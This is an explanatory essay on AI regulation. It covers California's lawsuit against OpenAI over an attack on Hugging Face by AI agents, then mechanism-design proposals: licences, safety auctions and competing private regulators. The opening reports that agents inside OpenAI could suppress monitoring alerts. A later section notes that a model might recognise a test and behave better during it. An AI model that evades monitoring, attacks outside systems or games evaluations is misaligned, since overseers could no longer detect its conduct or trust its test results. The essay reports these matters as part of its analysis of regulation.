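A rival's lawyers could also reasonably advise it to count its incidents less carefully and publish less about them, because much of the state's case against OpenAI comes from the company's own disclosures. These include the count of 80 incidents, an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research paper published in November. The attack on Hugging Face is an exception, since OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

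California says OpenAI disclosed too little. The state subpoenaed the company in September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The Attorney General has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Such information would help the state find what a company leaves out.

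If the state wins, the judge could still reward disclosure, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend, by setting a lower penalty for incidents OpenAI reported than for any it concealed. The Unfair Competition Law allows this because it requires judges to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was.

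## Licences, auctions and competing regulators: mechanism design for AI safety

Fines, inspections and lawsuits are meant to make firms obey an existing rule. In mechanism design, the designer first chooses a result, then looks for rules that will lead self-interested people to it.

A parent who wants to split a cake fairly between two children can let one cut it and the other choose first. The child who cuts expects to be left with the smaller piece, and so does best by cutting evenly. The parent doesn't have to measure the cake or trust either child. Economists apply the same reasoning to harder cases. They write down what each party knows and wants, assume that each will use its private knowledge for its own benefit, and look for rules under which each party's best choice is also the one the designer wants. The discount for firms that report their own violations and the paired safety floors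 for a developer and a specialist both work this way. Sometimes economists prove that no such rules exist, which is useful to know before a legislature passes a law.

### A licence that only compliant firms want

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can test a model from outside but can't see its code or training data. The regulator wants every firm with a compliant model to enter the market and every other firm to stay out by choice. To enter, a firm pays a fee, C, for a licence whose value depends on the model's test results, up to a maximum, R. The licence might, for instance, cap the price the firm can charge, with a higher cap for better results. The firm knows its own model, so it can work out whether the licence is likely to earn back the fee. The licences on offer must meet two conditions:

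non-compliant firm: expected value of every licence ≤ C

compliant firm: expected value of at least one licence > C

Under the simplest licence, a firm pays a fee C to have its model tested and gains access to the market, worth R, only if the model passes. Suppose R is $100 million, C is $1 million, and a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A firm with a bad model expects to gain 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million for a $1 million fee, so it applies. If 100 such firms apply, about five get in. To deter them, the regulator must raise the fee to $5 million or make the test strict enough that a bad model passes no more than 1% of the time. In general, firms with bad models are deterred only if their chance of passing is no higher than C/R.

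Statisticians often accept a 5% error rate by convention, whatever is at stake. At that rate, a developer that expected to earn $10 billion from a model would have to pay a fee of $500 million. A flat fee that large would keep out every small firm, so the fee would have to rise with expected revenue, which the firm again knows better than the regulator. A test can also be so strict that a good model's chance of passing falls below C/R, and then its owner stays out too. In a simulation where the fee was 15% of the market's value, the strictest tests passed so few good models that no good firm applied.

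### Two failures that add up to a pass

Singh and colleagues call the probabilities of a model's possible test results its evidence distribution. They prove that a scheme meeting both conditions exists exactly when the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that any blend of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the limit fails.

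The set of non-compliant models must be convex because a licence that excludes two models also excludes a blend of them. If a firm tosses a coin to decide which of the two answers each question, its expected payoff is the average of theirs, so if neither exceeds C, the blend's doesn't either. Conversely, if the set is closed and convex, each compliant model has a payoff formula that gives it a higher expected payoff than any non-compliant model. The regulator can then scale the formula so that no non-compliant model has an expected payoff above C.

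Checklists often fail this condition. Imagine a rule that a model must be more than 80% accurate for each of two groups of people.

| | Accuracy on group A | Accuracy on group B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | No |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | No |
| Random choice between them | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes |

The firm passes although neither model has improved. This could not happen with a single minimum, because a blend of two models that both score below 0.8 on group A also scores below 0.8. With two minimums, each model can make up for the other's failure. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce two requirements together by this method, even if it could enforce each one separately.

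*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a real rule with the same structure. A Chinese technical standard for chatbots and similar services requires a model to refuse at least 95% of test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. Suppose one model refuses all the forbidden questions but also 8% of the harmless ones, while another refuses 92% of the forbidden questions and 1% of the harmless ones. Each model fails one of the two requirements. But a service that picks one of them at random for each question, with equal odds, would on average refuse 96% of the forbidden questions and 4.5% of the harmless ones, which meets both requirements.

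Whether the coin toss is cheating depends on what the rule is for. In the first example, people in both groups get the right answer 85% of the time, and a court might accept that as fair treatment. In the second, someone with a question that only the laxer model would answer can keep asking until they reach it. The chance of reaching it within four attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

### The price of closing the gap

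A regulator can close this gap by treating every blend of failing models as a failure, but this also excludes some honest firms. In the accuracy example, a model that scores 1.0 on one group and 0.8 on the other narrowly fails, whichever group scores higher. A blend of two such models, one favouring each group, scores 0.9 on both. The stricter rule therefore has to reject any product whose average across the two groups is 0.9 or less. This would exclude a firm with a single model that scores 0.88 on both groups, although that model comfortably meets the original rule.

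The regulator could instead set a minimum for the average across groups. That rule satisfies the theorem, but it lets a firm offset poor results for one group with good results for the other, which the checklist was meant to prevent. Model 1 in the table would meet a minimum average of 0.8.

The theorem applies to a regulator that sees only test results. An inspector inside the company could see the coin toss and ask to test each model separately. A simple ban on switching between models would be too broad, because some AI services send different questions to different models for good reasons, such as saving money on easy questions.

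Singh and colleagues tested the theory in three small experiments. In the first, a firm mixed three banned patterns of test results in equal parts. A regulator that checked the mixture against each banned pattern separately gave the firm a licence, while one that also treated blends of the patterns as banned did not.

The second used photographs of birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could score well from the background alone. The researchers treated an ordinary model as non-compliant and one trained to handle unusual backgrounds as compliant. The fee was 15 and the licence could be worth up to 250. As test results accumulated, the value of the compliant model's licence rose to the maximum, while the ordinary model never earned back its fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

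The third experiment simulated firms under a fairness rule that required the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to be less than 0.6. The regulator's statistic overstated the gap, so a true gap of 0.5 measured about 0.58 on average. Firms with a gap of 0.5 might therefore decide not to take part even though they complied, and compliant firms took part only once their gap had fallen to about 0.45.

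### Paying firms to beat the pass mark

A pass mark gives a firm no reason to do more than pass. If approval is worth $30 million to a developer and reaching the pass mark costs $20 million, the developer makes $10 million by stopping there. Spending $25 million on a safer model would halve its profit, unless customers paid more for the extra safety. A developer that values approval at $19 million won't apply.

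Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding a contest. The regulator approves every model that passes, then pairs the approved models at random and gives a premium to the developer of the safer one in each pair. The premium might be a tax credit or a faster review. Economists call such a contest an all-pay auction, because everyone pays their bid whether they win or lose. The bid here is the money spent on making the model safer, which a losing developer can't get back. A developer does best by spending

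p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where p is the cost of reaching the pass mark, v is what the premium is worth to this developer, and F(v) is the share of competing developers that value it less. If those values are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, the extra spending comes to v²/20, in millions of dollars.

| Value of the premium | Chance of winning it | Spending above the pass mark | Expected gain after that spending |
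|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 20% | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| $6m | 60% | $1.8m | $1.8m |
| $10m | 100% | $5m | $5m |

Every developer now exceeds the pass mark, and the more a developer values the premium, the further it exceeds the mark. The contest also attracts new applicants. The developer that valued approval at $19 million would now apply if the premium were worth $6 million to it, because its expected profit is 19 − 20 + 1.8 = $0.8 million.

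In simulations, the auction raised spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a pass mark alone. Those gains depend on a generous premium, which averaged a quarter of a developer's total reward in the simulations. If approval were worth $3 billion, a premium on that scale would be worth about $1 billion. Bornstein and colleagues suggest a $10,000 tax credit as one possible premium, but this would have no effect on a developer with rewards that large. Faster review might have an effect if it brought a product to market months earlier.

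Random pairing can also be unfair, because the two safest models may be paired with each other, and one of their developers will get nothing. The regulator could repeat the draw many times and divide the premium according to wins, or base each developer's share on its rank, so that the middle-ranked developer gets half the premium.

The auction assumes that a developer can raise its score only by spending more on real compliance. To support this, Bornstein and colleagues trained models to classify faces by gender and varied the racial balance of the photographs. Raising the under-represented share from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unequal errors from 22.6 to 9.4. Better data costs more, and here it helped. But if training on the test questions raised the score more cheaply, the contest would be worse than an ordinary pass mark, because a firm would have to keep gaming the test as long as its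 rivals did instead of stopping once it had passed.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical skill to design and run the tests, while industry bodies have the skill but don't answer to voters. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and their later article, they propose a third arrangement.

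The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which one and switch between them. The private regulator would write detailed requirements, monitor the company and, if the government allowed it, collect fines. The government would check the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence. It might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

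For biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would award the licences, using a general principle at first and more specific measures as the science improved. Hadfield and Clark expect the guaranteed demand to draw investors and engineers into safety testing. They cite a 2024 calculation from Georgetown University that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. By choosing a regulator licensed in several countries, a company could also avoid separate procedures in each, while every country kept its own targets.

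In theory, private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on strictness, because all of them would have to achieve the outcome the government sets. One objection is that a company would prefer a lenient regulator, just as it would prefer a lenient auditor. A private regulator caught giving false passes could lose its whole business, but that risk deters it only if the government is likely to notice.

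Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and give two examples of governments that did not check enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. No public body formally oversaw the ratings, and the law shielded the agencies from liability for errors. In the second example, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, and government inspectors had repeatedly warned before the crashes that its oversight was inadequate.

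### How to pay a private regulator

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model how the government might keep private regulators honest by paying them. A regulator can be good, which costs it 1 unit and lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or poor, which costs nothing and catches nobody. AI companies see which kind they face before deciding how careful to be. The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's profits are:

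| How AI companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under the bounty, the government pays a regulator only when it catches a company cutting corners. A good regulator deters companies from doing this, so it catches nobody and loses money. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator earns its payment by deterring them.

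The last row of the table shows a weakness of the vigilant incentive. Once companies behave well whichever regulator oversees them, bad regulators make the most money, so standards fall and unsafe conduct can return. In the simulations, vigilant payments produced many good regulators but did not eliminate bad ones.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government agency that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The agency stopped more unsafe conduct, but it also slowed companies whose risks were small enough that society would have wanted them to go ahead. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer the market, but they also find that overregulation matters much less when accidents would greatly harm outsiders. The market's advantage is therefore probably smallest for catastrophic risks.

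Vigilant incentives require the government to discover what a private regulator missed, so it can't outsource all of its testing. Without some testing skill of its own, it wouldn't know which regulator's payment to take back. Bova and colleagues discuss bribery and other collusion between companies and regulators but leave them out of their model.

Private regulators would also need staff who understand advanced AI, and many of those people work for AI companies or own shares in them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea, suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

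Some legislators have taken up the idea under names such as "independent verification organisations". California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court. Under such a bill, certifiers sell legal protection as well as testing, so developers have even more to gain from finding a lenient one.

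### What the designs take for granted

All three designs need a measure of safety that firms can't easily game. A government can count car crashes and compare one private regulator's clients with another's, but it can't do the same for biological attacks. In Hadfield and Clark's example, the expert group would judge testing companies on whether their methods justify "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable, which is a proxy for safety. The licence theorem also relies on a proxy. It accounts for luck in testing a model on a limited number of questions, but not for a model that recognises the test and behaves better during it. Singh and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen standard could satisfy their theorem and still lend "false legitimacy" to weak rules.

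The designs also need a capable public authority, though it need not be very large. Depending on the design, it has to decide which test results count as non-compliant, score the models in an auction, or check the work of private regulators. Bornstein and colleagues leave the details of scoring to future work, but suggest that developers could submit their models for testing, with audits and the threat of legal action to deter cheating. Checking a sample of a private regulator's work may be enough if the regulator values its licence far more than any one client.

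The assumption that firms are rational is shaky, because a firm also has to know what it is selling. The licence scheme keeps out a developer that knows its model is non-compliant, but one that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee, and then only the test can stop it. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, as OpenAI's uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability showed. Incentives for firms to reveal information don't help a regulator when nobody has that information. Hadfield and Clark's proposal has an advantage here, because it would also pay people to find it.

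Finally, firms must act independently, which is hard to guarantee when there are so few of them. Two developers that each valued the auction's premium at $10 million would each spend $5 million above the pass mark, and one would win. If they secretly agreed to stop at the pass mark and split the prize, they would save $10 million between them. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and only a handful of groups can test them. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. Their proposal would suit hiring software or self-driving cars better, since more companies make or use them.

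### What has been tried

The evidence for the licence and the auction consists of proofs, simulations and small machine-learning experiments, in which no real company had money at stake. Parts of the designs have been used elsewhere for years.

The auction's premium resembles the vouchers that American drug regulators have offered since 2007. A company that develops a treatment for a neglected tropical disease can earn a voucher for faster review of another drug, and can sell it. Vouchers have sold for between about $67 million and $350 million, so faster review can be valuable enough to interest a large company. It is less clear whether the vouchers have led to more treatments. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office found few studies of this question, and they reported little or no effect.

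The best large-scale success is the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which grew out of the 1990 cap on power plants' emissions. From 1995, each plant had to hold a permit for every ton it emitted and could buy or sell permits. The government did not need to know which plants could cut pollution cheaply, because those plants gained by cutting more and selling their spare permits. Emissions fell substantially, at a lower cost than most forecasters had predicted, and nearly every plant complied. Monitors in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously, and a plant without enough permits automatically paid a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, which was several times the usual price of a permit.

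The Gujarat pollution experiment is closer to what an AI regulator would need, because it dealt with auditors who had a reason to lie. The plants could not choose their auditors, whereas companies in a regulatory market can choose their regulators, which is the feature that worries critics most.
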